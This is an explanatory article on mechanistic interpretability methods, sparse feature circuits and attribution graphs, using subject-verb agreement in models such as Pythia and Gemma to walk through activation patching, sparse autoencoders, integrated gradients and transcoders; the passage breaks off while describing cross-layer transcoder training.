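# Sparse feature circuits and attribution graphs: explaining how language models handle narrow syntactic tasks

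## What would it mean to explain a model's choice between "is" and "are"?

Sparse feature circuits and attribution graphs are methods for describing how a language model arrives at its output. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal activity relates to its behaviour. Each method splits that activity into many small units, called features, keeps the ones that matter for a given output, and traces the causal links between them. A sparse feature circuit usually describes a task, such as choosing the right verb form across many sentences, while an attribution graph describes a single prompt.

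Small grammatical problems are a convenient test for both methods because any English speaker can identify the right answer. The standard problem is subject-verb agreement. "The keys to the cabinet" continues with "are" because the verb takes its number from "keys", and current language models usually get this right. Explaining this behaviour requires identifying the parts of the model that produce the choice, describing what each part contributes, and supporting that account by changing those parts and observing the output.

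### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. After "The keys to the cabinet", "is" and "are" each have a logit, as do "of", "was" and thousands of other tokens.

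Nearly all current language models are transformers. Most circuit research relies on the description of this architecture in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first replaces each token with a vector. Each token position then has one running vector, the residual stream. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into logits.

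Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel, and a head moves information from one token position to another. Leaving out some details, the output of a head at position *i* is

h(x)ᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_O W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position *j*. The attention weights Aᵢⱼ set how much each earlier position contributes, and the matrices W_O W_V set what gets copied from there. These are separate computations: a head's attention can fall on the subject noun while the head copies only the noun's number and nothing about its meaning.

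An MLP layer, by contrast, processes each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result. Pythia-1b, an open model often used in research on agreement, has 16 layers with 8 attention heads each, a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, and 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer.

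In this example, the model has to produce the verb at the position of "cabinet", but the number of the subject enters three positions earlier, at "keys". MLP layers cannot move information between positions, so at least one attention head has to carry it. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) write in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* that the model must at least register the subject's number, move it to the position just before the verb, and favour the matching verb form there. An account of agreement is incomplete unless it identifies which parts of the model do each of these jobs.

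### Agreement as a test case

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the method of that name, used four sentence templates that recur in the literature.

| Structure | Example input | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
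| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

Changing the number of the subject, and nothing else, turns any of these into a contrastive pair. Yao and colleagues give "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". The usual measure of the model's preference on such an input is the logit difference:

logit(are) − logit(is) = log p(are) − log p(is)

The two sides are equal because softmax divides both probabilities by the same total. For the singular member of the pair the sign flips, and one subtracts in the other order to score the correct verb. On Yao and colleagues' test sentences, pythia-1b favours the correct form by 3.48 on average when a prepositional phrase intervenes, and by 6.49 in the simple case. Exponentiating gives odds of roughly 32 to 1 and 660 to 1, so the intervening phrase costs the model a good deal of its margin. (Some researchers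 use a difference or a ratio of probabilities instead, which makes raw effect sizes hard to compare between papers.)

The example includes "cabinet" to catch a model that makes the verb agree with the most recent noun instead of the subject. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), who worried about this shortcut, brought the test to neural networks in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. They trained an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sentence word by word, to predict whether the coming verb in Wikipedia sentences would be singular or plural. It erred in 0.83% of cases, but a version that received only the common nouns still erred in only 4.2%. Most sentences in ordinary text are so easy that high accuracy on them is very weak evidence that a model has learned syntax.

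But when the last noun before the verb was an agreement attractor, meaning that it differed in number from the subject, the nouns-only version failed 46.4% of the time and the full network about 6%. Linzen and colleagues also trained a network of the same type only to predict the next word. It did worse than chance on the hardest sentences, and they concluded that next-word prediction was not a sufficient training signal for this kind of grammar. Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues overturned that conclusion in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*. They ran the same diagnostic and found that LSTMs do learn these dependencies if they have enough capacity.

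Contrastive pairs tighten the control further. "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" have the same nearest noun, so a model that followed the nearest-noun rule would give the same logit difference for both. Any change in the logit difference must come from the subject. This control works only for the two "across" templates. In the simple template and within the relative clause, the subject is the nearest noun, so a circuit found on those sentences might not involve syntax.

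### From correlation to intervention

One way to look for grammatical number inside a model is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict "singular" or "plural" from the activations at some layer. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in those activations. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) point out that the probe may have learned the task by itself, and that the evidence is in any case only correlational. A vector can contain the subject's number without any later layer using it. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses causal methods for the same reasons.

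The causal alternative is activation patching. Marks and colleagues illustrate it with "The teacher" and "The teachers", taking as the metric *m* the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". To test one part of the model, say a single neuron, one proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on "The teacher" and record *m*, which should be negative.
2. Run it on "The teachers" and store the neuron's activation, a_patch.
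3. Run "The teacher" again, but overwrite the neuron's activation with a_patch, let all later layers recompute, and record *m* once more.

The change in *m* is the indirect effect of that neuron:

IE = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

The "do" marks an intervention, in which the experimenter sets the value by hand. A large positive effect means that the neuron, given its plural value, pushes the model towards "are" even though the sentence is singular. An effect near zero is harder to interpret, because the neuron may have nothing to do with grammatical number, or other parts of the model may compensate for the change.

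In pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues replaced one attention head's output at the final position with its output on the other sentence of the pair. The average preference for the originally correct verb fell from +3.48 to −1.25. Swapping the whole sentence takes it to −3.48, so replacing that one head's output produced about 68% of the full change.

Patching inserts the opposite information. Ablation removes a part's own information, and the experimenter has to decide what to put in its place. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that using zero gave noisy results, possibly because later layers depend on the part's average value as a roughly constant offset. They preferred mean ablation, which substitutes the part's average over a reference set of inputs. When Yao and colleagues mean-ablated the same head in pythia-1b, the preference fell to +1.15. It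 shrank towards zero but kept its sign, as one would expect when the intervention removes information about grammatical number without supplying the wrong number.

Mean ablation erases only what varies across the reference set. Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one name occurs twice. Averaging over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name repeats, which the task depends on, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead. For agreement, the analogous choice is a balanced mix of singular and plural subjects, because a head ablated with an average over plural sentences alone still transmits "plural".

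### From important neurons to circuits

Finlayson and colleagues applied this kind of intervention to subject-verb agreement in transformers. They measured the indirect effect of individual neurons in several sizes of GPT-2 and two other models, over six sentence structures. When the verb directly followed its subject, the effects in GPT-2 grew steadily towards the higher layers. When anything stood between them, even one adverb, the effects peaked in the lowest layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then dropped. The researchers took this as a sign of two distinct mechanisms. It is decent evidence that the processing differs, but measuring effects by layer does not show how the neurons work together. They also found no consistent results for attention heads, which is awkward because attention has to move information from the subject to the position where the model predicts the verb.

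Wang and colleagues got further with a different task. In a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, gives the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of cases, and the mean difference is 3.56.

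"Interpretability in the Wild" treats the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges, and defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. It works backwards from the logits, patching the paths between heads, and finds a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that a name has occurred before. Others use that signal to steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies whichever name still receives attention into the output. This explains much more than a list of important neurons would, because it describes an algorithm, and we can predict from each step what an intervention should do.

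Two of Wang and colleagues' findings are reasons for caution. Some heads copied the name only after the heads that normally do it had been knocked out, so an ablation can activate heads that were idle before. The circuit also contains no MLP layers, yet knocking out all of them after the first destroyed the model's performance, although knocking out any one of these later layers did little damage. Wang and colleagues also proposed criteria for judging a circuit, among them faithfulness (whether the circuit alone performs the task as well as the full model) and completeness (whether it contains every part the model uses), but their circuit did not pass the hardest tests.

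### Why single neurons are hard to read

A circuit of heads shows how information moves through the model but not what that information is, because each head outputs a vector with dozens of dimensions that can carry several kinds of information. Neurons are smaller units, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, program code and proper names. Finding such a neuron in an agreement circuit would explain little about how the model chooses between "is" and "are".

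The leading account of why this happens is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, start from the idea that a network represents each property of the input, each feature, as a direction in the space of activations. An activation vector is then a weighted sum,

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and xᵢ its strength on the current input. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions. The number of *nearly* perpendicular ones, though, grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore pack in more features than it has dimensions, provided it can tolerate some interference among them.

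Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five in a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, activating one feature also produces a reading of about 0.31 for each neighbour and −0.81 for the other two. The network's nonlinearity can remove the negative values, and the 0.31 is noise that does little harm when features are sparse, because neighbours are then rarely active together.

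It is less certain how far this applies to real language models. Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Superposition predicts polysemantic neurons, but a network with dimensions to spare would also have them if its features lay at an angle to its neurons. Such an angle is more or less expected in the residual stream, because rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that connects to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no special reason to expect single coordinates of the stream, which Marks and colleagues also count as neurons, to be meaningful.

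Either way, the remedy is to look for directions, which dictionary learning does by training a second, small network on the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder, the most common type, learns a long list of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them plus an error, the part it fails to reconstruct. The idea is much older than language models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to decades of work on sparse coding. Attribution graphs use a related network, the transcoder, which imitates the computation of an MLP layer.

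Researchers have no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three, one of which equates features with concepts that humans can understand. They leaned towards defining features as properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, but nobody can check this directly. Work on feature circuits instead uses a practical definition, in which a feature is any direction that the trained dictionary finds. These directions are active on few inputs and often have a readable meaning, such as "plural noun". The model's later layers may not rely on the same directions, so features need to be tested with interventions as much as neurons do.

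### One task or one prompt

An explanation of agreement can cover the task as a whole or a single sentence. Marks and colleagues explain the task. They take sentences built from a template, average each feature's effect at each position over many examples, and keep the features whose average is large. This keeps features that respond to plural nouns in general and mostly drops those that respond only to "keys". But if Finlayson and colleagues are right that GPT-2 handles subjects next to the verb differently from subjects separated from it, averaging over both kinds of sentence would describe a mix of two processes that the model never uses.

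An attribution graph avoids this because it covers a single prompt, including whatever is peculiar to that prompt. But it doesn't support claims about another sentence until someone builds a graph for that sentence too and compares the two. The results also depend on the target, the quantity being explained. Some features raise the logits of "is" and "are" equally because a verb is due after "The keys to the cabinet". These features can dominate a graph traced back from the logit of "are" alone, but they cancel out when a circuit is selected by the difference between the two logits.

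## How is a sparse feature circuit found?

Marks and colleagues introduced a method that requires a language model, sparse autoencoders trained on that model's activations, a set of contrastive pairs, and a metric such as the logit difference. They applied it to the open models Pythia-70M, which is very small and has six layers, and Gemma-2-2B, which has 26.

### Splitting activations into features

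A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x from one place in the model and decomposes it:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a feature, a direction of length 1. Its activation fᵢ(x) is never negative and is zero for most features on any given input. The vector b is a constant offset, and the error ε(x) is what the other terms don't reproduce.

An encoder computes the feature activations, and a decoder turns them back into a reconstruction x̂:

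f = ReLU(W_E(x − b) + b_E)

x̂ = W_D f + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the columns of W_D are the directions vᵢ. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise

L = ‖x̂ − x‖₂ + λ‖f‖₁

The reconstruction term ‖x̂ − x‖₂ is the length of the error. The penalty λ‖f‖₁ is the sum of all feature activations multiplied by a constant λ, which Marks and colleagues set to 0.1 for Pythia-70M.

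An example shows why the penalty leads to sparse features. Suppose plural nouns shift x by 3 units along some direction. One feature pointing that way can represent the shift with a penalty of 0.1 × 3 = 0.30. Two perpendicular features, each at 45 degrees to the shift, would each need an activation of about 2.12, for a total penalty of 0.42. Training therefore favours a single feature aligned with the shift. The directions must keep length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making them longer and the activations smaller.

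Marks and colleagues trained each of their Pythia dictionaries on about 2 billion tokens of The Pile, a large text collection. Some features stop activating during training, so every 25,000 steps the researchers reinitialised those that had been silent for the previous 12,500. Even so, only 12% to 45% of the features in a finished dictionary activated at least once on a batch of 512 tokens. (That is a small sample, and some of the others may simply be rare.)

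Marks and colleagues used 19 dictionaries for Pythia-70M, one for the token embeddings and three for each of its six layers (attention output, MLP output and residual stream). Each dictionary has 32,768 features, 64 times the number of dimensions in the activation, which gives about 620,000 features per token position across all 19. For Gemma-2-2B, they used Gemma Scope, a ready-made suite with 16,384 features per dictionary.

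During a forward pass, researchers replace each x with the right-hand side of its decomposition. The two sides are numerically equal, so the model's output doesn't change. But each fᵢ(x) and ε(x) is now part of the computation, so researchers can overwrite it or take a gradient with respect to it. A node of the circuit is one feature or one error at one token position.

### Why the errors stay in

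The method keeps ε(x), though discarding it would be simpler, because the model works worse on reconstructions alone. In Pythia-70M the error accounts for 1% to 17% of the variance, depending on the dictionary. When Marks and colleagues replaced only the residual stream after layer 3 (counting from 0) with its reconstruction, the average loss on the next token rose by 0.58, so the typical probability of the right token fell by a factor of about 1.8. A circuit found after replacing the activations at all 19 places would describe a much worse model than the one under study.

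Keeping the error as a node makes the decomposition exact and exposes gaps in the dictionary. If the error node at "keys" has a large effect on the choice between "is" and "are", the dictionary lacks something about grammatical number. The error's share of the variance cannot show this, because an error with 5% of the variance could still contain much of the information the task depends on. In an earlier version of their paper, Marks and colleagues remarked that better autoencoders generally gave circuits whose error nodes had a smaller share of the total effect, and suggested judging autoencoders by this share.

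However, an error node is a vector, with 512 dimensions in Pythia-70M, and nobody can say what it represents. A circuit with many important error nodes could therefore predict the results of interventions fairly well but explain little.

### Estimating every effect at once

A node's score is its indirect effect, which is the change in the metric when that node alone takes the value it has on the other sentence of the pair. Measuring this exactly takes one forward pass per node, so the computation grows as *nk* for *n* examples and *k* nodes, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes. On a sentence of six tokens, Pythia-70M has about 3.7 million feature nodes. Most of them are zero on both sentences, so they cannot have any effect and can be skipped. The 19 dictionaries together still average nearly 1,900 active features per token, so each pair of sentences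 needs thousands of forward passes, even in a model that is tiny by current standards.

Attribution patching avoids most of this work. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, presents it as a linear approximation to activation patching. The gradient of the metric with respect to a node, ∇ₐm, is the rate at which *m* changes when the node's activation changes slightly and all later layers respond. Multiplying that rate by the actual difference between the two sentences gives the estimate:

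ÎE = ∇ₐm (at a_clean) · (a_patch − a_clean)

This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion. It takes little compute because backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train neural networks, computes the gradients for all nodes in one backward pass from the metric on the clean sentence. Besides that pass, the procedure needs only one forward pass on each sentence to store the activations.

Take "The teacher" as the clean input, "The teachers" as the patch input, and log P(are) − log P(is) as the metric. Suppose a singular-noun feature has an activation of 2.0 on "teacher" and 0 on "teachers", and that the gradient is −0.8, so that each extra unit of the feature lowers the metric by 0.8. Then

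ÎE = −0.8 × (0 − 2.0) = 1.6

Turning the feature off should raise the metric by 1.6, which multiplies the odds of "are" against "is" by about five. By contrast, a feature that responds to any noun, with an activation of 3.0 on both sentences, has an activation difference of zero, so its estimated effect is zero whatever its gradient. This is correct because the feature carries no information about grammatical number.

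The gradient for a feature equals ∇ₓm · vᵢ, the response of the metric to a small push of the activation vector along the feature's direction. If a program calculates the error as x − x̂, every feature gets a gradient of zero, because strengthening a feature raises x̂ and lowers the error by the same amount, leaving their sum unchanged. Marks and colleagues prevent this by treating the error as a constant in the backward pass. That alone would distort the gradients for earlier layers, so they also copy the gradient at each x directly past the dictionary.

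### Flat stretches and integrated gradients

A gradient describes only the effect of small changes around the clean activation, but the change to the other sentence's value can be large. If the gradient is close to zero at the clean activation, the score will be small "regardless of how much the activation itself matters" (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026).

The simplest case is a metric that saturates. Let m = min(a, 1), and let the activation a go from 2 on the clean input to 0 on the patch input. The metric falls from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the curve is flat at a = 2, so the gradient is 0 and attribution patching gives 0 × (0 − 2) = 0. Attention can saturate in a similar way in a real model. A head that already places 99% of its attention on the subject will barely respond to a slightly stronger signal from the subject, but it might attend to something else entirely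 if that signal disappeared.

Integrated gradients, an older technique for explaining a network's predictions, replaces the single gradient with an average over points between the two activations:

ÎE_ig = (1/N) Σ_α ∇ₐm (at α·a_clean + (1 − α)·a_patch) · (a_patch − a_clean)

Marks and colleagues use N = 10, with α = 0, 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 0.9. In the example, these values of α put *a* at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8. The slope is 1 at the five points below 1 and 0 at the four points above it. At a = 1.0 exactly, the curve has a corner, and we count the slope there as 0. The average slope is then 0.5, and 0.5 × (0 − 2) = −1, the true effect. (Counting the slope at the corner as 1 would give −1.2, which is a reminder that ten points are only an approximation.)

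This average converges to the exact effect as the number of points grows, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, provided only one node moves. Moving many nodes along their lines together handles them in parallel, but then only their combined effect is exact in the limit. The difference matters when two features can substitute for each other. Suppose the metric is m = min(*a* + *b*, 1), and *a* and *b* both go from 1 to 0. Exact patching gives each feature an effect of 0, because either one alone keeps the metric at 1. Moving them together gives each an effect of −0.5. That is wrong as an estimate of the indirect effect, but it is arguably better for selecting a circuit, because exact patching would drop both features even though the metric depends on nothing else.

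Integrated gradients take more compute than attribution patching. Nodes can share a pass only if none of them lies downstream of another, since changing the earlier node would change the later one. The compute therefore grows with the number of stages the model computes in sequence. In Pythia-70M, the attention and MLP blocks in each layer do not feed each other, so they can share a stage. That leaves 13 stages, one for the embeddings and two for each of the six layers.

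| Method | Passes for one contrastive pair | In Pythia-70M, on six tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 2 forward, then 1 forward per node | thousands |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 3 in total |
| Integrated gradients, N = 10 | 2 forward, then 10 forward and 10 backward per stage | about 130 forward and 130 backward |

In Gemma-2-2B the attention output feeds the MLP of the same layer, so the same count gives 78 stages and about 780 passes in each direction. That is practical for one task, but *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes significant scalability problems with the approach.

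Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, used a variant that needs less computation. It combines integrated gradients with edge attribution patching, which scores the connections between components by the same linear estimate. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), this variant interpolates between the two inputs' embeddings instead of between the values of each node, so one set of passes yields gradients for the whole model, however deep it is. But everything upstream of a node has also partly changed when its gradient is taken, so the result is not quite the effect of changing one node in an otherwise clean run.

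### How good are the estimates?

Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact patching on 30 inputs from their relative-clause data. Attribution patching was accurate for most features and errors, but it underestimated the true effects in the layer 0 MLP and in the residual stream of the early layers. Integrated gradients were much more accurate there, so the researchers used them for their circuits. They do not explain why effects in early layers are harder to estimate, but a plausible reason is that swapping one word for another greatly changes the early activations at that position, and that nearly all of the model's nonlinear steps lie between those activations and the output.

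Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) found much worse agreement in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. They compared the two kinds of score for edges between model components and obtained an R² of only 0.27. Their line of best fit suggested that the linear estimate made effects look about twice as large as they were. For the edge with the most extreme estimate, the metric followed a concave curve as they moved the activation towards the other input's value, so the initial slope overestimated the effect. The linear estimate can evidently be too high or too low. Marks and colleagues may have seen a better match partly because patching one sparse feature usually changes a vector less than patching a component's whole output does.

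A weak match matters less if the estimate is used only to pick out the most important nodes. Syed and colleagues report in their title that their approximate scores did better at finding circuits than the established automated method, which tests edges one by one. Hanna and colleagues found that, on many tasks, circuits selected with integrated gradients reproduced the model's behaviour better than those selected with the plain gradient. Exact patching still sometimes produced better circuits than either approximation.

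Researchers are still improving these estimates. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) lists cancellation among the known failures. When a node's effects along different routes nearly offset each other, a small error on one route can badly distort the total. The paper proposes a second-order correction, which uses the metric's curvature as well as its slope. Measuring curvature only at the clean activation would not help with min(a, 1), because the curve is straight around a = 2. RelP, a 2025 method, replaces the gradients with coefficients from another attribution technique.

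### Choosing the nodes

Marks and colleagues average the estimates over the dataset and keep every node whose average effect exceeds a threshold T_N in absolute value. The circuit therefore includes nodes that push the model towards the wrong verb as well as nodes that push it towards the right one.

The threshold has the same unit as the metric. When the metric is a difference of log-probabilities, T_N = 0.1 keeps the nodes that change the odds between the two verbs by roughly 10% or more. The singular-noun feature from the example, at 1.6, would be kept. For agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1 for Pythia-70M, which gave a circuit of 86 nodes, and 0.073 for Gemma-2-2B, which gave 223 nodes.

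The researchers chose these values by hand, rather than deriving them from the model, so that a person could annotate every node and still see the full range of feature types. Lowering the threshold adds nodes without removing any, so the method produces a nested family of circuits, and the published diagram is one of them.

Selecting nodes one at a time can also miss small effects that add up to a large one. A hundred features with an effect of 0.05 each would all fall below a threshold of 0.1, although together they might shift the metric by 5. If a model spreads information about grammatical number over many such features, the diagram will look simpler than the computation is.

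A node can pass the threshold without being interpretable. The Gemma dictionaries contain features that are active mainly on the marker at the start of every text. Some of these features have large effects on the output, but Marks and colleagues could not interpret them and left them out of the annotation.

### Scoring the edges

The selected nodes say which features matter. To say how they fit together, the method also needs a score for each connection from an upstream node *u* to a downstream node *d*. The definition resembles the one for nodes. Set *u* to its value on the patch sentence, hold every node between *u* and *d* at its clean value, and compute what *d* would become. The weight of the edge is the change in the metric when *d* takes that value. The linear estimate multiplies three quantities:

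weight(u → d) ≈ ∇_d m · ∇ᵤd (nodes in between held fixed) · (u_patch − u_clean)

Holding the nodes in between fixed is necessary because *u* can reach *d* along several routes, either straight through the residual stream or by way of the attention and MLP layers. An ordinary gradient of *d* with respect to *u* includes all of these routes. In the earlier version of their paper, Marks and colleagues removed the indirect ones by subtraction, replacing ∇ᵤd with

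∇ᵤd − Σₖ ∇ₖd · ∇ᵤk

where *k* runs over the nodes in between.

To illustrate the correction with made-up numbers, suppose the singular-noun feature *u* goes from 2.0 to 0. Let *d* be a feature one layer later that favours singular verbs, and let the metric's gradient with respect to *d* be −0.6. Raising *u* by one unit raises *d* by 0.7 in total. Of this, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 passes through an MLP feature *k*, because one unit of *u* adds 0.4 to *k* and one unit of *k* adds 0.5 to *d*. The direct effect is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, so the weight of the edge from *u* to *d* is −0.6 × 0.5 × (0 − 2.0) = 0.6. Without the correction, the weight would be 0.84, and the graph would count the extra 0.24 that passes through *k* twice.

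The published version gets the direct part by blocking the gradient at every node in between, so the backward pass doesn't follow the indirect routes. In a simple case like this one, blocking and subtraction give the same result. Blocking is safer when one intermediate node feeds another, as attention feeds the MLP in Gemma-2-2B, because careless subtraction could remove the same route twice if it passes through both nodes.

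Scoring edges takes more computation than scoring nodes because each downstream node needs its own backward pass, so it helps to score only the edges between nodes that have already passed the threshold. Error nodes would need the most passes, because an error in Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions and a naive calculation would take a backward pass for each. Marks and colleagues avoid this by taking the dot product of the error vector and the metric's gradient with respect to it, with the gradient held constant. One more backward pass from the resulting number gives the weights of the edges into that error node.

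A second threshold, T_E, removes weak edges. In the agreement circuits, it is about a tenth of the node threshold, T_N (0.01 when T_N is 0.1, and 0.05 when T_N is 0.5). A lower threshold for edges makes sense because one node's effect may be divided among many outgoing edges.

### Combining examples

A circuit for a task has to combine the scores from many sentences, and the method depends on whether the sentences share a template. In sentences with the same template as "The secretaries near the cars", the subject is always the second word and the other noun is always the fifth. For such sentences, Marks and colleagues treat the same feature at two positions as two nodes, and average each node's effect over the examples. A feature for plural nouns can therefore be in the circuit at the subject but not at "cars".

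If a feature responds only to "secretaries", and that noun appears in one of a hundred sentences, an effect of 2.0 in that sentence gives an average of 0.02, which is below the threshold.

The effects of pairs that run in opposite directions do not cancel, because the metric is always the log-probability of the verb that fits the patch sentence minus that of the verb that fits the clean sentence. With "The teachers" as the clean input and "The teacher" as the patch input, the metric is log P(is) − log P(are), and the singular-noun feature goes from 0 to 2.0. If the gradient has the same size as before, it is now +0.8, and the estimated effect is again 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6.

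In free text, the fifth word of one passage doesn't correspond to the fifth word of another, so Marks and colleagues add up a feature's effects over all positions in a passage and then average over passages. Each feature therefore appears in the circuit only once. This loses information about where a feature acts. It can also hide a feature that has opposite effects at two positions, because effects of +0.5 and −0.5 within a passage sum to zero.

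### Inputs without a partner

Contrastive pairs are easy to write for agreement and hard to write for most things that a language model does. When Marks and colleagues have only single inputs, they replace a_patch with zero in all the formulas. The indirect effect becomes the change in the metric when the node is switched off:

IE = m(x | do(a = 0)) − m(x)

and the attribution-patching estimate becomes −∇ₐm · a. They used this variant, with sums over positions, to study a classifier that predicts professions from short biographies, and to find circuits for thousands of next-token behaviours that a clustering algorithm had picked out of ordinary text. In the latter case the metric was the negative log-probability of the token that actually came next. (An attribution graph also starts from a single input but builds its edges differently.)

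The change doesn't affect the estimate for the singular-noun feature on "The teacher", which is still 1.6 because the feature's activation on "The teachers" was already zero. The general noun feature has an activation of 3.0 on both sentences, so its effect with the pair was exactly zero. With a single input and the log-probability of the next word as the metric, its effect could be large, and features for grammatical number may make up only a small part of the resulting circuit.

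Zero is a natural value for a sparse feature, since most features are inactive on most inputs. But later layers always receive some error along with the features, so setting an error node to zero puts the model in a state that ordinary text would almost never produce.

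## How is an attribution graph built?

An attribution graph is built from a modified version of the model, in which transcoders replace the MLP layers and the attention patterns keep the values they had on the prompt under study. Its edges are exact for that modified model, whereas the edges of a sparse feature circuit are estimates, because one feature usually affects another through nonlinear parts of the original model.

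### From autoencoders to transcoders

Suppose one SAE feature before an MLP layer responds to plural nouns, and another after the layer promotes plural verbs. The MLP links them through its neurons. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function, and a single SAE feature usually involves many neurons. Patching can measure how strongly the first feature affects the second on a given sentence, but the effect may differ on another sentence because the neurons are in a different state.

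*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the problem with a feature for Polish surnames. Patching might show that this feature activates some later feature on one input, but we still wouldn't know whether English surnames would activate it too, or whether Polish surnames always do.

Their solution is the transcoder, which takes the same input x as an MLP layer and learns to produce the layer's output:

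z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

A transcoder has essentially the same architecture as an SAE, but it is trained to reproduce the MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reproducing its own input. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector *e* (a row of W_enc), which determines how strongly the feature activates, and a decoder vector *d* (a column of W_dec), which is the direction the feature adds to the residual stream.

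The direct contribution of feature *i* to a feature *j* in a later layer, at the same token position, is then

zᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The dot product dᵢ · eⱼ depends only on trained weights, so it is the same for every sentence. Only the activation zᵢ varies.

A transcoder still contains a ReLU, but Ge, Zhu and colleagues, who published a similar method a month earlier in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), explain why it improves on the MLP. The nonlinearity is now inside individual features, which are sparse and mostly readable, instead of in a dense layer of neurons between them. Once a feature is active, its value depends linearly on the features that feed into it.

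The change of dictionary does not seem to make features harder to read. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from the same layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which, and found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. (This is one layer and a small sample, so it can only rule out a large loss.)

Agreement also needs connections between positions. Both papers treat attention weights as fixed, which makes each head's output linear, so the contribution of a feature at "keys" to a feature at "cabinet" is again an activation multiplied by a number. Ge and colleagues added a separate step to explain the attention weights, attributing a head's attention score to pairs of features, one at each position.

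The two groups also had to decide which nodes to keep. Dunefsky and colleagues worked backwards from a chosen feature and kept only the strongest inputs at each step. Ge and colleagues removed all error nodes, since nobody can interpret them, and then ran a single backward pass that stopped at any node whose score fell below a threshold. Stopping there prevents earlier nodes from getting credit for effects that pass through a discarded node.

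### Cross-layer transcoders

In March 2025, Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, in which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed these ideas into the attribution graph. The paper studies an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models. The method keeps error nodes in the graph, as Marks and colleagues did, and replaces the ordinary transcoder with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT).

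A CLT feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations there are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

JumpReLU outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. Every layer *k* up to and including ℓ has its own decoder matrix for writing to layer ℓ, and the reconstruction of the MLP output y(ℓ) adds up their contributions:

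ŷ(ℓ) = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k)

Training minimises the sum of two losses:

L_MSE = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²

L_sparsity = λ Σ_ℓ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i(ℓ)‖ · aᵢ(ℓ))

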